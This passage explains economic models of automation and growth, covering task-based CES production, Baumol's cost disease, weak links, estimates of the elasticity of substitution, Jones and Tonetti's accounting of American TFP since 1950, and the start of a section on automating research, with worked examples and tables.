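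The pattern is less reassuring for AI for the same reason. A loom could not do the work of a telephone operator, so each new task stayed with people until someone invented a machine for it. A system that can learn most kinds of work could do new tasks without a new invention for each one. Daniel Susskind makes a similar argument in *A World Without Work* (2020), objecting that economists simply assume people will be better placed than machines to do whatever work is in demand. Acemoglu is also unsure where the new tasks for people will come from, and told MIT, "I don't think we know those yet".

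Cheaper labor gives workers only limited protection. It makes inventing tasks for people more profitable, as the 2018 model requires, but only if there are new tasks that people can do more cheaply than machines. People may still keep work that a machine can do if the machine is too expensive or in use elsewhere, but their wage then cannot rise above what the machine would cost, and it falls as machines get cheaper. The historical record supports a low q for machines built for one purpose, but it is much weaker evidence about machines that can learn a new task as quickly as a person can.

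Jones and Tonetti leave out new tasks because adding tasks lowers output when σ is below 1. Suppose a fixed amount of resources is spread evenly over a growing number of equally productive tasks. Output is then proportional to the number of tasks raised to the power 1/(σ − 1). If σ is 2, 10 percent more tasks raise output by 10 percent, because variety is useful in itself. If σ is 0.3, the value they use, the same increase lowers output by about 13 percent, because every task is essential and each new one is another that has to get done. Acemoglu and Restrepo avoid this problem by retiring an old task for every new one.

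Jones and Tonetti instead keep the list of tasks fixed and let inventors find new procedures for them, such as using a tractor to till the soil. Firms use whichever procedure is cheapest, so a new one has the same effect as making capital or labor more productive at that task. They also tried a version in which new goods bring new tasks. It was much more complicated and gave many of the same predictions, though they consider it worth further research.

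The choice affects what the model implies about labor, because Acemoglu and Restrepo assume that new tasks favor people, while a new procedure can favor either people or machines. Jones and Tonetti's estimates suggest that new procedures have mostly favored machines. They find that, in American business since 1950, growth in labor's productivity within tasks and all other productivity growth except that of machines add up to about −0.1 percent a year. That number should be clearly positive if new procedures had kept making people much better at their work, unless something else was lowering productivity at the same time. The result depends on a rough measure of past automation, but it gives little support to the idea that new work for people has been the main source of growth.

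## Baumol's cost disease when tasks are complements

Aghion and colleagues reconcile automation with steady growth by assuming that tasks are complements, so that spending shifts away from whatever machines make cheap. William Baumol described this kind of shift in the 1960s, now called Baumol's cost disease, in which a rising share of spending goes to things that are essential and slow to improve.

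### Two sectors with unequal progress

Baumol (1967), in *Macroeconomics of Unbalanced Growth*, divided the economy into activities where output per hour rises steadily and activities where it hardly rises. He attributed the difference to the role of labor. Someone who buys an air conditioner doesn't care how many hours of work went into it, so manufacturers can keep cutting the hours. In teaching and live music, people pay for the work itself. A half-hour horn quintet takes two and a half hours of labor to perform, and critics and audiences would object to any attempt to reduce it.

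In his model, labor is the only input. Productivity is constant in the slow sector and grows at the rate r in the fast one:

$$Y_1 = aL_1, \qquad Y_2 = b\,e^{rt}L_2$$

Workers can change sectors, so both sectors pay the same wage. The cost of a unit of slow output relative to a unit of fast output is therefore b·e^{rt}/a, which rises without limit. If r is 2 percent a year, the relative price of a concert doubles every 35 years, even though the musicians' productivity stays the same.

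The effect on growth depends on how buyers respond. Baumol worked out two cases, which correspond to an elasticity of substitution (σ) between the two outputs of one and zero. If buyers always split their spending in the same proportions (σ = 1), workers stay where they are and the slow sector's output becomes an ever smaller share of the total. If buyers insist on a fixed ratio of the two outputs (σ = 0), workers have to keep moving into the slow sector, and growth declines toward zero. The table shows these two cases and one in between, all starting with half of the workers in each sector and r at 2 percent.

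| σ | Growth at the start | After 50 years | After 100 years | Workers in the slow sector after 100 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0% | 0.5% | 0.2% | 88% |
| 0.5 | 1.0% | 0.8% | 0.5% | 73% |
| 1 | 1.0% | 1.0% | 1.0% | 50% |

The word "disease" is slightly misleading, because nobody becomes poorer. The quintet still takes two and a half hours of labor, and everything else takes less than it used to. According to *Baumol's Cost Disease in Times of Rising Income Inequality* (2022), Baumol was convinced that growing economies could afford to spend a rising share of their income on health care and education.

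*Baumol's Diseases* (Nordhaus, 2008) tested the predictions on American industries between 1948 and 2001. Industries with slow technological progress had rising relative prices, and their real output fell relative to other industries. Several of them still took a growing share of employment or of the economy's value added. This fits an elasticity between zero and one, since buyers cut back on what had become expensive but still spent more on it.

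A low elasticity is only one possible explanation. Baumol noted that demand for retailing and higher education rises with income, so richer households might spend a larger share on them even if prices didn't change. The productivity of services is also hard to measure, a problem that *Revisiting Baumol's Disease* examines. If statisticians miss improvements in medical care, they overstate the rise in its price and understate the growth of its output.

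Baumol also claimed that an activity's technology determines which group it belongs to, and this claim has held up less well. He put retailing among the slow activities, but in the figures Jones and Tonetti use, TFP in American retailing grew by 1.7 percent a year between 1987 and 2017, the same rate as in car manufacturing. An activity can leave the slow group if machines take over enough of its tasks, which Baumol's model doesn't allow for.

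### Output when machines do some of the tasks

Aghion and colleagues model automation as moving tasks out of the slow group one at a time. They start from the CES function over tasks, with σ below one, so ρ is below zero. One unit of capital or one worker produces one unit of a task.

Firms again spread capital evenly over the automated tasks and workers evenly over the others, which gives each automated task K/β units of capital and each manual task L/(1−β) workers:

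$$Y = A\left[\beta\left(\frac{K}{\beta}\right)^{\rho} + (1-\beta)\left(\frac{L}{1-\beta}\right)^{\rho}\right]^{1/\rho}$$

Collecting the powers of β and 1−β gives

$$Y = A\left[\beta^{1-\rho}K^{\rho} + (1-\beta)^{1-\rho}L^{\rho}\right]^{1/\rho}$$

With σ = 0.5, ρ is −1 and the function becomes easy to compute by hand:

$$Y = \frac{A}{\beta^2/K + (1-\beta)^2/L}$$

Suppose A and L are 1 and machines do half of the tasks. Increasing capital from 10 units to 100 raises output from 3.64 to 3.96, a gain of only 9 percent. However much capital the economy adds, output never exceeds 4, because the single unit of labor still has to do the other half of the tasks.

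For any σ below one, this ceiling is

$$Y_{\max} = A\,L\left(\frac{1}{1-\beta}\right)^{\frac{1}{1-\sigma}}$$

Adding machines can't raise the ceiling, but automating more tasks raises it a lot. In the example, the ceiling rises from 4 with 50 percent of tasks automated to 100 with 90 percent and 10,000 with 99 percent. With σ at 0.3, the three ceilings are about 2.7, 27 and 720. The ceiling disappears only when every task is automated (β = 1).

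### Weak links

Jones and Tonetti call tasks weak links when σ is below one, because every task is then essential. If an economy has a finite number of equally weighted tasks, its output can't exceed the amount of the scarcest one, even with infinite amounts of the others. Jones and Tonetti credit the idea to Michael Kremer (1993) and Jones (2011).

Jones (2026) points out in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* that desktop computers have about 100 million times as many transistors as people had access to in the 1970s, but their users are not 100 million times as productive. A computer can invert a matrix almost instantly, but someone still has to decide which matrix to invert. Jones concludes that growth will speed up only once machines have taken over the vast majority of weak links.

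He adds that weak links may bring the dangers of AI forward even as they delay its benefits, since damage to one essential link does great harm. A CES function with σ at 0.5 shows the asymmetry. If the economy starts with equal amounts of every task, producing ten times as much of 1 percent of them raises total output by 0.9 percent, while producing a tenth as much lowers it by 8 percent.

### How automation changes the capital share

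Dividing capital's income by labor's, as for the simple CES function, gives

$$\frac{\text{capital income}}{\text{labor income}} = \left(\frac{\beta}{1-\beta}\right)^{1-\rho}\left(\frac{K}{L}\right)^{\rho}$$

Automating more tasks raises the first factor in this ratio, so capital's share of income rises, as in Zeira's model. Adding capital per worker lowers the second factor, because ρ is negative, which reduces capital's share.

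In the example with half of the tasks automated, capital earns 9 percent of income when K is 10 and 1 percent when K is 100. For capital's share to stay at 9 percent while K grows tenfold, β would have to rise from 50 to 76 percent. In general, the capital share stays constant if the ratio β/(1−β) rises by (1−σ) percent for every 1 percent increase in capital per worker.

So the capital share can rise or fall as automation continues, depending on which force is stronger. Aghion and colleagues point out that economists could model how research leads to automation, but the outcome would depend on detailed assumptions that nobody knows how to choose yet. They therefore take the path of β as given and study its effects.

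### Why automation augments labor and dilutes capital

The production function can also be written with a multiplier on each input:

$$Y = A\left[(BK)^{\rho} + (CL)^{\rho}\right]^{1/\rho}, \qquad B = \beta^{-\frac{1}{1-\sigma}}, \quad C = (1-\beta)^{-\frac{1}{1-\sigma}}$$

When β rises, C rises but B falls, so automation has the same effect as making workers more productive and machines less productive, the opposite of what one might expect.

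This happens because automation concentrates a fixed number of workers on fewer tasks, which were holding output down, and spreads a fixed amount of capital over more tasks, so each gets less. Using machines for more tasks is an advantage in itself, but when tasks are complements, the thinner spread of capital has a larger effect on B. When σ is above one, the signs reverse.

With σ again at 0.5, L at 1 and K at 10, raising β from 0.5 to 0.6 lowers B from 4 to 2.8 and raises C from 4 to 6.25. Output rises 40 percent, from 3.64 to 5.10, because labor was the scarce input. If K were 0.5, the same increase in β would lower output from 1.33 to 1.14. Automation raises output only if each automated task has more capital than each manual task has labor, which is the adoption condition from the Cobb-Douglas case.

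American data fit this pattern. Jones and Tonetti estimate that in the private business sector since 1950, B has fallen by about 1 percent a year while C has risen by 2.3 percent a year. Their B and C also include A and all other improvements in capital and labor, so the fall in B is more surprising than if B reflected only automation.

### Steady growth with ever fewer tasks for people

Automation can supply the labor-augmenting progress that balanced growth requires, provided C grows at a constant rate. Suppose machines take over a constant fraction θ of the remaining manual tasks each year:

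$$\frac{d\beta}{dt} = \theta(1-\beta)$$

The share of tasks left to people, 1−β, then shrinks at the rate θ but never reaches zero, and C grows at θ/(1−σ). As β approaches one, so does B, and the model approaches a standard growth model with labor-augmenting progress. Output per person therefore also grows at θ/(1−σ) in the long run.

The long-run capital share follows from the ratio of capital to output, which settles at s/(g+δ), where s is the saving rate, g is the growth rate and δ is depreciation:

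$$\text{capital share} \rightarrow \left(\frac{A\,s}{g+\delta}\right)^{\rho}$$

If σ is 0.5 and machines take over 1 percent of the remaining tasks each year, growth is 2 percent a year. With A at 1, a saving rate of 20 percent and depreciation of 5 percent, the capital share approaches 35 percent. Aghion and colleagues simulate a similar case, in which C also grows by 2 percent a year, and the capital share settles near one third.

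The table follows the example from a year in which machines do none of the tasks. The capital stock is assumed to have adjusted to the current growth rate, which stays between 1.8 and 2.0 percent after the start. The last two columns show the share of national spending that goes to 1 percent of all tasks, depending on whether people or machines do them.

| Year | Tasks automated | Capital share | Spending on 1% of tasks, by machine | Spending on 1% of tasks, by hand |
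|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0% | – | 1.0% |
| 100 | 63% | 14% | 0.2% | 2.3% |
| 200 | 86% | 26% | 0.3% | 5.5% |
| 300 | 95% | 31% | 0.3% | 14% |

A task's share of the economy's spending rises while people do it and falls sharply once machines do. Aghion and colleagues use this to explain why agriculture and manufacturing have shrunk as a share of GDP. After 300 years in their model, people do only 5 percent of the tasks but still earn more than two thirds of all income.

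The case works only under fairly narrow conditions. The value of one third depends on the saving rate and on A, so it is not a prediction. If each machine and each worker did twice as much (A = 2), the capital share would settle at 17.5 percent.

Automation also must not be too fast relative to investment. In the example, the capital stock can't grow by more than 15 percent a year in the long run, even when machines do nearly everything. If machines took over 10 percent of the remaining tasks each year, C would grow by more than 20 percent a year and labor would stop being the scarce input. Capital's share would then rise to 100 percent and growth would settle at 15 percent.

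A more serious restriction is that A has to be constant, so that automation is the only kind of technical progress and a machine never gets better at a task it already does. If A grew by 0.4 percent a year in the example, the capital share would eventually shrink by about a third per century. Faster automation could offset this for a while, but then growth would no longer be steady. When automation is just fast enough to keep the capital share constant and the workforce is fixed, output grows at

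$$g_Y = g_A + \beta\,g_K$$

If capital grows about as fast as output, this is roughly g_A/(1−β), which is Zeira's multiplier with the automation share in place of the capital share. As β rises, growth speeds up even though the capital share doesn't change. Aghion and colleagues show this in a simulation where A grows by 2 percent a year and the capital share stays constant for 150 years. A constant capital share is therefore not enough to satisfy Kaldor's facts, which also include steady growth.

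They get closer to American history by alternating thirty-year periods of automation with thirty-year periods without any, while A grows by 0.4 percent a year throughout. At one point in the simulation, the capital share is high and growth is slow, as in the United States in recent years. But they chose the timing to produce this result, and they say that other parameter values would give a wide range of outcomes, so the simulation shows only that the model can fit the facts, not that it explains them.

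The pace of automation in this model also doesn't respond to costs. By year 100 in the table, doing a task by hand costs about 120 times as much as doing an automated task by machine. Automating another task would then be very profitable, so we would expect inventors to try hard to do it.

### What infinite productivity in some tasks would add

Jones and Tonetti use weak links to set an upper bound on how much AI could raise output through a given set of tasks. They ask what would happen if machines became infinitely productive at those tasks and nothing else changed.

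In a CES function, a group of tasks receives a share of spending equal to its share of the sum inside the brackets. Call this cost share s. When the group's output goes to infinity, its term goes to zero because ρ is negative, and the sum shrinks to 1−s of its former size. Raising this to the power 1/ρ gives the new level of output relative to the old:

$$\frac{Y_{\text{new}}}{Y_{\text{old}}} = (1-s)^{1/\rho} = \left(\frac{1}{1-s}\right)^{\frac{\sigma}{1-\sigma}}$$

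For small s, the gain is about σ/(1−σ) times s. At σ = 0.5 this equals s, so automating tasks that cost 2 percent of GDP can add about 2 percent to GDP, however good machines become at them.

Jones and Tonetti apply the formula to software, which is about 2 percent of American GDP, and to all cognitive work, which they put at half of labor income, or a third of GDP. The formula keeps the amount of all other work fixed, but if AI did all cognitive work, the people who do it now could move to other jobs. The last column of the table shows the gain if they did, assuming that they are as productive as the people already in those jobs, that the workforce in manual tasks doubles, and that capital stays fixed.

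| σ | Software | Cognitive work | Cognitive work, with displaced workers in other jobs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.9% | 19% | 48% |
| 0.5 | 2.0% | 50% | 100% |
| 0.75 | 6.2% | 238% | 368% |

Jones and Tonetti report that infinite productivity in cognitive work, a third of the economy, would raise output by 18 percent at σ = 0.3 (the calculation gives 19). They conclude that this is quite small. It is, but the gain more than doubles if workers move, and it depends heavily on σ, growing without bound as σ approaches one.

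At σ = 0.5, a tenfold increase in the output of software tasks already produces 1.8 of the 2.0 percent gain that infinite productivity in those tasks would produce. Further improvements in software can add only about 0.2 percentage points, so larger gains have to come from improving other tasks.

### The evidence on σ

Jones and Tonetti base their value of 0.3 for σ mostly on estimates of the elasticity between capital and labor, which they treat as an upper limit on σ.

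In *Measuring Capital-Labor Substitution*, Gechert, Havranek and colleagues (2022) collected 3,186 estimates of that elasticity from 121 studies. The average was 0.9, close to the Cobb-Douglas value of one. They attribute the high average to publication bias, to studies that rely on differences between countries, and to studies that omit the condition that firms choose their capital to maximize profit. Correcting for all three lowers the average to 0.3.

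Oberfield and Raval (2021), in *Micro Data and Macro Technology*, used data on individual American factories to estimate the elasticity of substitution between capital and labor. When machines become cheaper, a factory may replace some of its workers, and factories that already rely on machines may gain business from those that don't. Combining these effects, they found an elasticity of 0.5 to 0.7 for manufacturing as a whole, with a slight decline since the 1970s. In a 2014 version of the paper, they found about 0.7 in the United States and substantially higher values in less-developed countries.

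These results all indicate that capital and labor are complements in the United States. If the capital-labor elasticity is an upper limit for σ, then σ is also below one. Its exact value is much less certain. An upper limit of 0.7 is consistent with a σ of either 0.3 or 0.6. Even with the displaced workers idle, infinite productivity in cognitive work would raise GDP by 19 percent if σ is 0.3 and by 84 percent if it is 0.6. The best estimates from factory data also cover only manufacturing, while most of the tasks that people still do are in services.

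The fall in computers' share of income since 2000 is more direct evidence, although two forces act on that share as well. The share rose by about 0.6 percentage points during the boom of the late 1990s, probably because firms were giving computers new tasks faster than computing was getting cheaper. After the boom, they probably did so more slowly than computing was getting cheaper. New tasks push the share up, so a fall despite them suggests that the tasks computers do are strong complements to the other tasks.

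### Small changes and large ones

All of these estimates come from changes in prices and quantities that economies have experienced. The CES function, which economists chose largely for convenience, assumes the same elasticity at every ratio of inputs, even when one input is a million times as plentiful as another. The ceiling on output depends on σ staying below one at those extremes, and an estimate of 0.5 for American factories can't establish that.

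The elasticity could be higher for large changes. When a price rises by 10 percent, people mostly keep doing what they did before, but when it rises tenfold, they look for a different way to meet the same need. Baumol's horn quintet, for example, is no more productive in the concert hall than it used to be, but Baumol acknowledged that the mass media had created close substitutes for live performance and raised productivity spectacularly. Elasticities are also higher in less-developed countries, which suggests that they depend on how an economy is organized.

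It could also turn out to be lower. People may automate the easiest human work first and still want a person for what is left, such as looking after a confused patient at night. The best evidence for a lower value comes from computers. The number of transistors on a chip has risen by a factor of about 50 million since the 1970s, a larger change than most forecasts about AI require, yet computers still account for only 3 percent of business income. Complementarity has evidently persisted through this increase, at least for the tasks that computers could do.

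Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, makes a broader version of the objection. Parameters calibrated on past decades describe what to expect if past trends continue, and AI progress since the early 2020s might be a reason to revise them. Coey's examples are the parameters of the idea production function, but the same doubt applies to σ. He also expects firms to aim their research at the tasks that hold output back, since those are the most valuable to improve. He suggests that people and AI may do many of these tasks together. Better AI would then make people more productive at the bottlenecks, which can't happen in a model where either labor or capital does each task alone.

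Coey concedes that suggesting extensions is much easier than building a model that includes them. His argument about directed research is still hard to dismiss, since manual tasks cost 120 times as much as automated ones in the example above. But it mainly concerns how fast β rises, and someone can accept it and still assume a low σ. At σ = 0.3, increasing the automated share of tasks from 90 to 99 percent raises the ceiling on output about 27-fold. Much of the disagreement about growth would therefore remain even if everyone agreed on σ.

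## Automating more tasks versus improving the machines that do them

Automation can raise output at the extensive margin, where machines take over tasks that people did before, or at the intensive margin, where more or better machines do tasks that are already automated. *A Framework for Economic Growth with Capital-Embodied Technical Change* (Jones and Liu, 2022) illustrates both with computing. In the 1950s, the "computers" at NASA were people who did calculations. When electronic machines replaced them, the task passed from labor to capital and the automation share β rose. The faster computers that followed did the same task better, which is a gain at the intensive margin. Takeoff models such as Epoch AI's GATE also separate the two margins.

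### Both margins in one example

The table uses the economy from the Baumol example, with σ at 0.5, one unit of labor, 10 units of capital and half of the tasks automated. It compares automating another quarter of all tasks with having ten times as much capital. A machine that does ten times as much work counts the same as ten machines, so the third row covers both more machines and better ones.

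| | Output | Capital share | Wage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start (β = 0.5, K = 10) | 3.64 | 9% | 3.31 |
| More tasks automated (β = 0.75, K = 10) | 8.42 | 47% | 4.43 |
| More or better machines (β = 0.5, K = 100) | 3.96 | 1% | 3.92 |
| Both (β = 0.75, K = 100) | 14.68 | 8% | 13.47 |

Raising the share of tasks that are automated to three quarters more than doubles output and increases capital's share of income. Multiplying capital by ten without automating more tasks adds only 9 percent to output and reduces capital's share. Each change raises output more when the other happens too. Once three quarters of the tasks are automated, ten times the capital adds 74 percent to output. Together, the two changes quadruple the wage.

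But the example doesn't show which margin is the better investment, because automating another quarter of all tasks might be far harder than building ten times as many machines.

### Steady growth long before full automation

When both changes happen together, the capital share ends up almost where it started. Jones and Liu built a growth model on this. (This is Benjamin Jones. Charles Jones wrote the paper with Tonetti, and both Joneses worked with Aghion.)

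Engines, electrification and computers are all improvements in capital, but steady growth requires labor-augmenting progress. In the model meant to solve this puzzle, people never get better at any task. All progress consists of machines taking over more tasks and getting better at the ones they already do.

Jones and Liu summarize the quality of the machines in an index, written M here. Its scale is such that doubling M halves the average share of spending that goes to an automated task. With σ at 0.5, machines have to become four times as productive for that to happen. The capital share is then

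$$\text{capital share} = \frac{\beta}{M}$$

If machines do half of the tasks and M is 1.5, capital earns a third of all income. If the machines' share of tasks then rises to 60 percent and M rises to 1.8, capital still earns a third.

The multipliers B on capital and C on labor show why growth can be steady. With M included they are

$$B = \left(\frac{M}{\beta}\right)^{\frac{1}{1-\sigma}}, \qquad C = \left(\frac{1}{1-\beta}\right)^{\frac{1}{1-\sigma}}$$

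Automation still lowers B, but better machines raise it. If β and M grow at the same rate, B stays constant while C keeps rising. The economy as a whole then behaves as though only the workers had become more productive, even though every invention improves a machine.

If machines take over a constant fraction θ of the remaining manual tasks each year, output per person grows at θ/(1−σ). Aghion and colleagues' model has the same long-run growth rate, but its capital share stabilizes only once people have almost no tasks left. In Jones and Liu's model, the capital share can be constant whether machines do 20 percent of the tasks or 90 percent.

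Suppose σ is 0.5, capital earns a third of income, and machines take over 1 percent of the remaining manual tasks each year, each as soon as a machine can do it as cheaply as a person. The income from these tasks, which is 1 percent of labor income or 0.67 percent of GDP, then goes to capital instead of labor. To keep the capital share constant, spending on the tasks that machines already did has to fall by the same 0.67 percent of GDP, which is 2 percent of that spending. This requires the machines to become about 4 percent more productive each year. Output per person then grows by 2 percent a year.

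This can continue indefinitely, even though β can't exceed one. M is an average over all automated tasks, and the newest ones lower it because their machines are only just good enough to replace people. Jones and Liu's estimates for American manufacturing, as Jones and Tonetti summarize them, show little growth in the average productivity of machines since 1960, but individual machines may still have improved.

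In the basic model, no mechanism keeps automation and machine improvement advancing at matching speeds. Jones and Liu also present a version in which firms choose how much research to do on each, and balanced growth follows from the model's basic parameters. They suggest that slower improvement in machines could explain both the slower growth and the lower labor share in the United States. Faster automation would also reduce labor's share, but it should have raised growth.

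### The moment of the switch

Jones and Tonetti use a similar framework to ask how much of past American growth came from automation. The amount of task i that gets done is

$$Y_i = \psi_{K,i}K_i + \psi_{L,i}L_i$$

ψ_K,i is what a unit of capital produces at task i, and ψ_L,i is what a worker produces. Both can differ between tasks and change at different speeds. A third kind of productivity, A, multiplies the output of the whole economy and covers everything else, such as better products or less waste. A faster computer raises ψ_K at the tasks computers do. It doesn't make workers better at manual tasks, but it may raise their wages because the tasks are complements.

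Suppose a firm pays people $100,000 a year for a task that a machine could do for $105,000. If the machine's cost falls by 5 percent a year relative to wages, the firm switches after about a year, when the two costs are equal. A machine adopted at that point saves nothing at first, which makes it what Acemoglu and Restrepo call a so-so technology. Ten years later, it does the task for 40 percent less than people would.

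For the economy as a whole, this means that automation drops out of the equation for TFP growth:

$$\text{TFP growth} = \hat{A} + \hat{\psi}_L + s_K\left(\hat{\psi}_K - \hat{\psi}_L\right)$$

The hats stand for yearly growth rates, averaged over the tasks that machines or people do, and s_K is the capital share. The last term is the gain from machines improving faster than people. Automation matters only indirectly, by keeping s_K from falling as the machines improve.

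The gain from automating a task starts at zero only if the machine's cost falls gradually below a person's. If a machine is already much cheaper than a person when it first appears, the firm gains immediately. This might happen more often with AI than with earlier machines, since a new model could be cheaper than people at many tasks as soon as it is released.

The share of growth due to automation therefore depends on what is counted. Jones and Tonetti compare the question with asking how much growth comes from new companies. The share is large if it includes everything Apple and Google have done since their founding, but almost nothing if it includes only their first year. Markus' Academy's *Past Automation and Future AI* (2026), a summary of a talk they gave to a Princeton webinar series in February, puts automation's share at around half. The latest version of the paper, from March, puts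 it at zero for the switch to machines alone and 87 percent under a broader definition.

### Seventy years of American business

Jones and Tonetti split the growth of American business TFP since 1950 into its sources, which requires an estimate of how fast machines took over manual tasks. They estimate that this rate, θ, was 1.7 percent of the remaining manual tasks a year, with the automated share of tasks rising from about a third in 1950 to 81 percent in 2023.

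With σ at 0.3, that much automation raises C by 1.7/0.7, or 2.4 percent a year. This is slightly more than C's actual growth of 2.3 percent, so Jones and Tonetti estimate the combined contribution of A and people's productivity at their tasks at about −0.1 percent a year. The remaining 1.3 points of TFP growth have to come from machines improving faster than people. The gap between the two rates of improvement adds to TFP growth only in proportion to capital's 35 percent share, so it must have been much larger than 1.3 points, and they estimate it at 3.6 percentage points a year.

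People hardly got better at their work in seventy years, apart from gains due to better education, which the statistics account for separately. Jones and Tonetti compare graduates today with graduates in 1950, and today's are probably not much better at inverting matrices or writing essays without a computer.

For this calculation, Jones and Tonetti also assume that newly automated tasks used at least as much labor, on average, as the tasks that people kept. They base this on Moravec's paradox, which holds that tasks that are hard for people tend to be easy for machines, and vice versa. People evolved over millions of years to walk and see, but not to play chess. When every task is essential, an economy has to put more labor into the tasks that people are bad at, so automating those first frees a lot of labor. If the assumption is right, −0.1 is an upper limit and 3.6 is a lower limit.

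### What if automation had stopped in 1950?

To measure automation's contribution in a broader sense, Jones and Tonetti imagine that firms could never use machines for any task that was still manual in 1950. In this scenario, machines and people still improve at each task at their historical rates.

As in the example with ten times the capital, the capital share falls, this time from 35 percent to almost zero instead of rising to 42 percent, and the machines' lead over people hardly matters anymore. TFP growth drops by 1.0 of its 1.2 percentage points a year, or 87 percent before rounding. Over the whole period, TFP would have risen by about 12 percent instead of 140 percent.

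The table gives the results by sector. The last column shows the results if automation had stopped in 1950 for private business and agriculture and in 1987 for the other sectors.

| | TFP growth per year | Automation rate (θ) | A and people's productivity (at most) | Machines' lead over people (at least) | Growth lost without new automation (at least) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Private business | 1.2% | 1.7% | −0.1% | 3.6 points | 87% |
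| Agriculture | 3.3% | 2.0% | 1.5% | 3.2 points | 28% |
| Computers | 12.8% | 4.2% | 9.0% | 9.5 points | 20% |
| Motor vehicles | 1.7% | 2.4% | −0.5% | 5.5 points | 57% |
| Retail trade | 1.7% | 1.6% | 0.2% | 8.5 points | 50% |
| Software | 1.8% | 3.2% | 0.0% | 3.8 points | 50% |

Machines improved at least 3 percentage points a year faster than people in every sector. The loss is largest for private business as a whole, mainly because the freeze starts 37 years earlier there than in most individual sectors, so the capital share has more time to collapse.

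TFP growth required both automating more tasks and improving the machines, so the 87 percent doesn't mean that everything else accounts for the other 13. If machines had improved only as fast as people, TFP growth would have been −0.1 percent a year, so all of the growth could equally be attributed to better machines.

The experiment also assumes that research would have continued as before, but inventors who couldn't automate anything new would probably have worked on something else, such as better machines for the old tasks or better methods for people. Jones and Tonetti acknowledge this and treat the exercise as a way of accounting for the past. The 87 percent figure is probably too high as a prediction of what a ban on automation would have done.

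### How the automation dates were measured

The least reliable of these numbers is θ. Jones and Tonetti used OpenAI's Deep Research tool, rather than research assistants, to search the literature on each sector. They asked it to list essential tasks that people could in principle do and that existed both in 1950 and today. Then they asked it what fraction of each task firms had automated at roughly ten-year intervals, and averaged the answers across tasks.

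The instructions given to the tool could introduce errors. They include a reminder not to neglect tasks that are now fully mechanized, which is reasonable but could bias the list toward tasks that machines have since taken over. The version for the car industry refers to "the fraction of farms" that had automated a task, apparently left over from the agriculture version. Jones and Tonetti don't have standard errors yet, but plan to get them by repeating the exercise many times.

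Leaving out tasks that appeared after 1950 may matter more. Acemoglu and Restrepo estimate that new tasks for people almost made up for automation until 1987. If they are right, machines' share of all tasks rose more slowly than their share of the tasks on a 1950 list.

The table shows how much the results for private business depend on σ and θ.

| | σ = 0.1 | σ = 0.3 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.3, θ halved |
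|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and people's productivity, per year | 0.4% | −0.1% | −0.9% | 1.1% |
| Machines' lead over people | 2.2 points | 3.6 points | 6.2 points | 0.1 points |
| TFP growth lost without new automation | 57% | 87% | 134% | not reported |

A loss of 134 percent means TFP would have fallen. A higher σ makes past automation look more important because the same amount of automation then raises C by more. But at σ = 0.5, everything except the machines' lead would have reduced TFP by 0.9 percent a year for seven decades, which is hard to believe. If σ is that high, the tool has probably overestimated how fast automation progressed.

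Halving θ almost eliminates the result. Jones and Tonetti give no figure for the lost growth in that case, but a lead of 0.1 points on about a third of the economy could account for only about 3 percent of TFP growth. The result also almost disappears if θ is right but newly automated tasks used only half as much labor as the average manual task. The estimate depends just as much on Moravec's paradox as on the language model.

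Some of the evidence for automation doesn't depend on either. The yearly fall of 1.0 percent in B and the rise in C come from official statistics alone, and Jones and Tonetti note that the economist Alwyn Young had already found a similar pattern in other data. If there had been no automation, these trends would mean that people had improved at their tasks 3.3 points a year faster than machines, which seems implausible in the computer age. If σ is 0.3 and newly automated tasks used an average amount of labor, θ must have been about 0.8 percent a year for machines to have kept pace with people. So there is good reason to think that substantial automation took place. But the machines' estimated lead comes entirely from the difference between this 0.8 and the tool's 1.7, and each tenth of a point in θ changes the lead by 0.4 points.

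The results have also changed between drafts. In the January 2026 version, Jones and Tonetti reported a lead of at least 5 points a year in every sector and found that stopping automation in 1950 would have removed essentially all TFP growth. They called the use of ChatGPT the "weak link" in their results. The March version is still preliminary, and its numbers may well change again.

The blog post *weak links and limits to economic growth* (Bayesian Investor, 2026) objects that the data end between 2017 and 2023, too early to show much effect from AI systems that can transfer what they learn from one task to another. That is a fair reason not to project the historical θ forward.

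## Automating the tasks of research

In the models so far, productivity A either stays constant or grows at a rate that the modeler picks. But productivity grows because people do research, and research also consists of tasks, such as searching the literature, running experiments and solving equations. Aghion and colleagues therefore apply the task framework to research itself. How much automating these tasks raises growth depends on how quickly new ideas become harder to find.

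### Why steady growth needs more and more research

Charles Jones proposed the most common idea production function in 1995:

$$\frac{dA}{dt} = \kappa S^{\lambda} A^{\phi}$$

S is the number of researchers and κ is a constant. If λ is one, doubling the number of researchers doubles the number of discoveries. If λ is below one, discoveries less than double, for example because several teams chase the same idea. If φ is positive, earlier discoveries help with later ones, as the microscope helped biologists. If φ is negative, the same effort adds less to A than it used to because people have already found the easiest ideas.

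Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate, κS^λ/A^{1−φ}. As long as φ is below one, a fixed number of researchers produces slower and slower growth, because the denominator rises with A. For growth to stay constant, the number of researchers has to grow at a rate g_S, and then

$$g_A = \frac{\lambda\, g_S}{1-\phi}$$

If λ is 1 and φ is −2, the number of researchers has to grow by 3 percent a year for A to keep growing by 1 percent a year. Each time A doubles, maintaining that growth rate takes eight times as many researchers.

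*Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020) provides the best-known evidence, comparing research effort with progress in various industries, products and firms. Doubling the density of computer chips takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s. If density doubles every two years, it grows by about 35 percent a year. The number of researchers grows by about 7 percent a year, and together these rates imply a φ of about 0.8 if λ is 1. For the American economy as a whole, the usual estimate of φ is about −2. The two values aren't directly comparable, since a 1 percent rise in chip density is a much smaller achievement than a 1 percent rise in the productivity of a whole economy. But both are below one, so steady progress requires more and more research.

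These growth rates determine only the ratio λ/(1−φ), which is about one third for the whole economy. A λ of 1 with a φ of −2 fits the data as well as a λ of 0.5 with a φ of −0.5, so it is hard to tell how much of the problem comes from ideas getting harder to find and how much from duplicated work.

### What partial automation does to growth

Aghion and colleagues set λ to 1 and replace the number of researchers with a CES function of research tasks:

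$$\frac{dA}{dt} = A^{\phi}\left[(BK)^{\rho} + (CS)^{\rho}\right]^{1/\rho}$$

B and C are the same multipliers as in the production of goods, but β is now the share of research tasks that machines do. For simplicity, workers make goods without capital, so all machines work in research.

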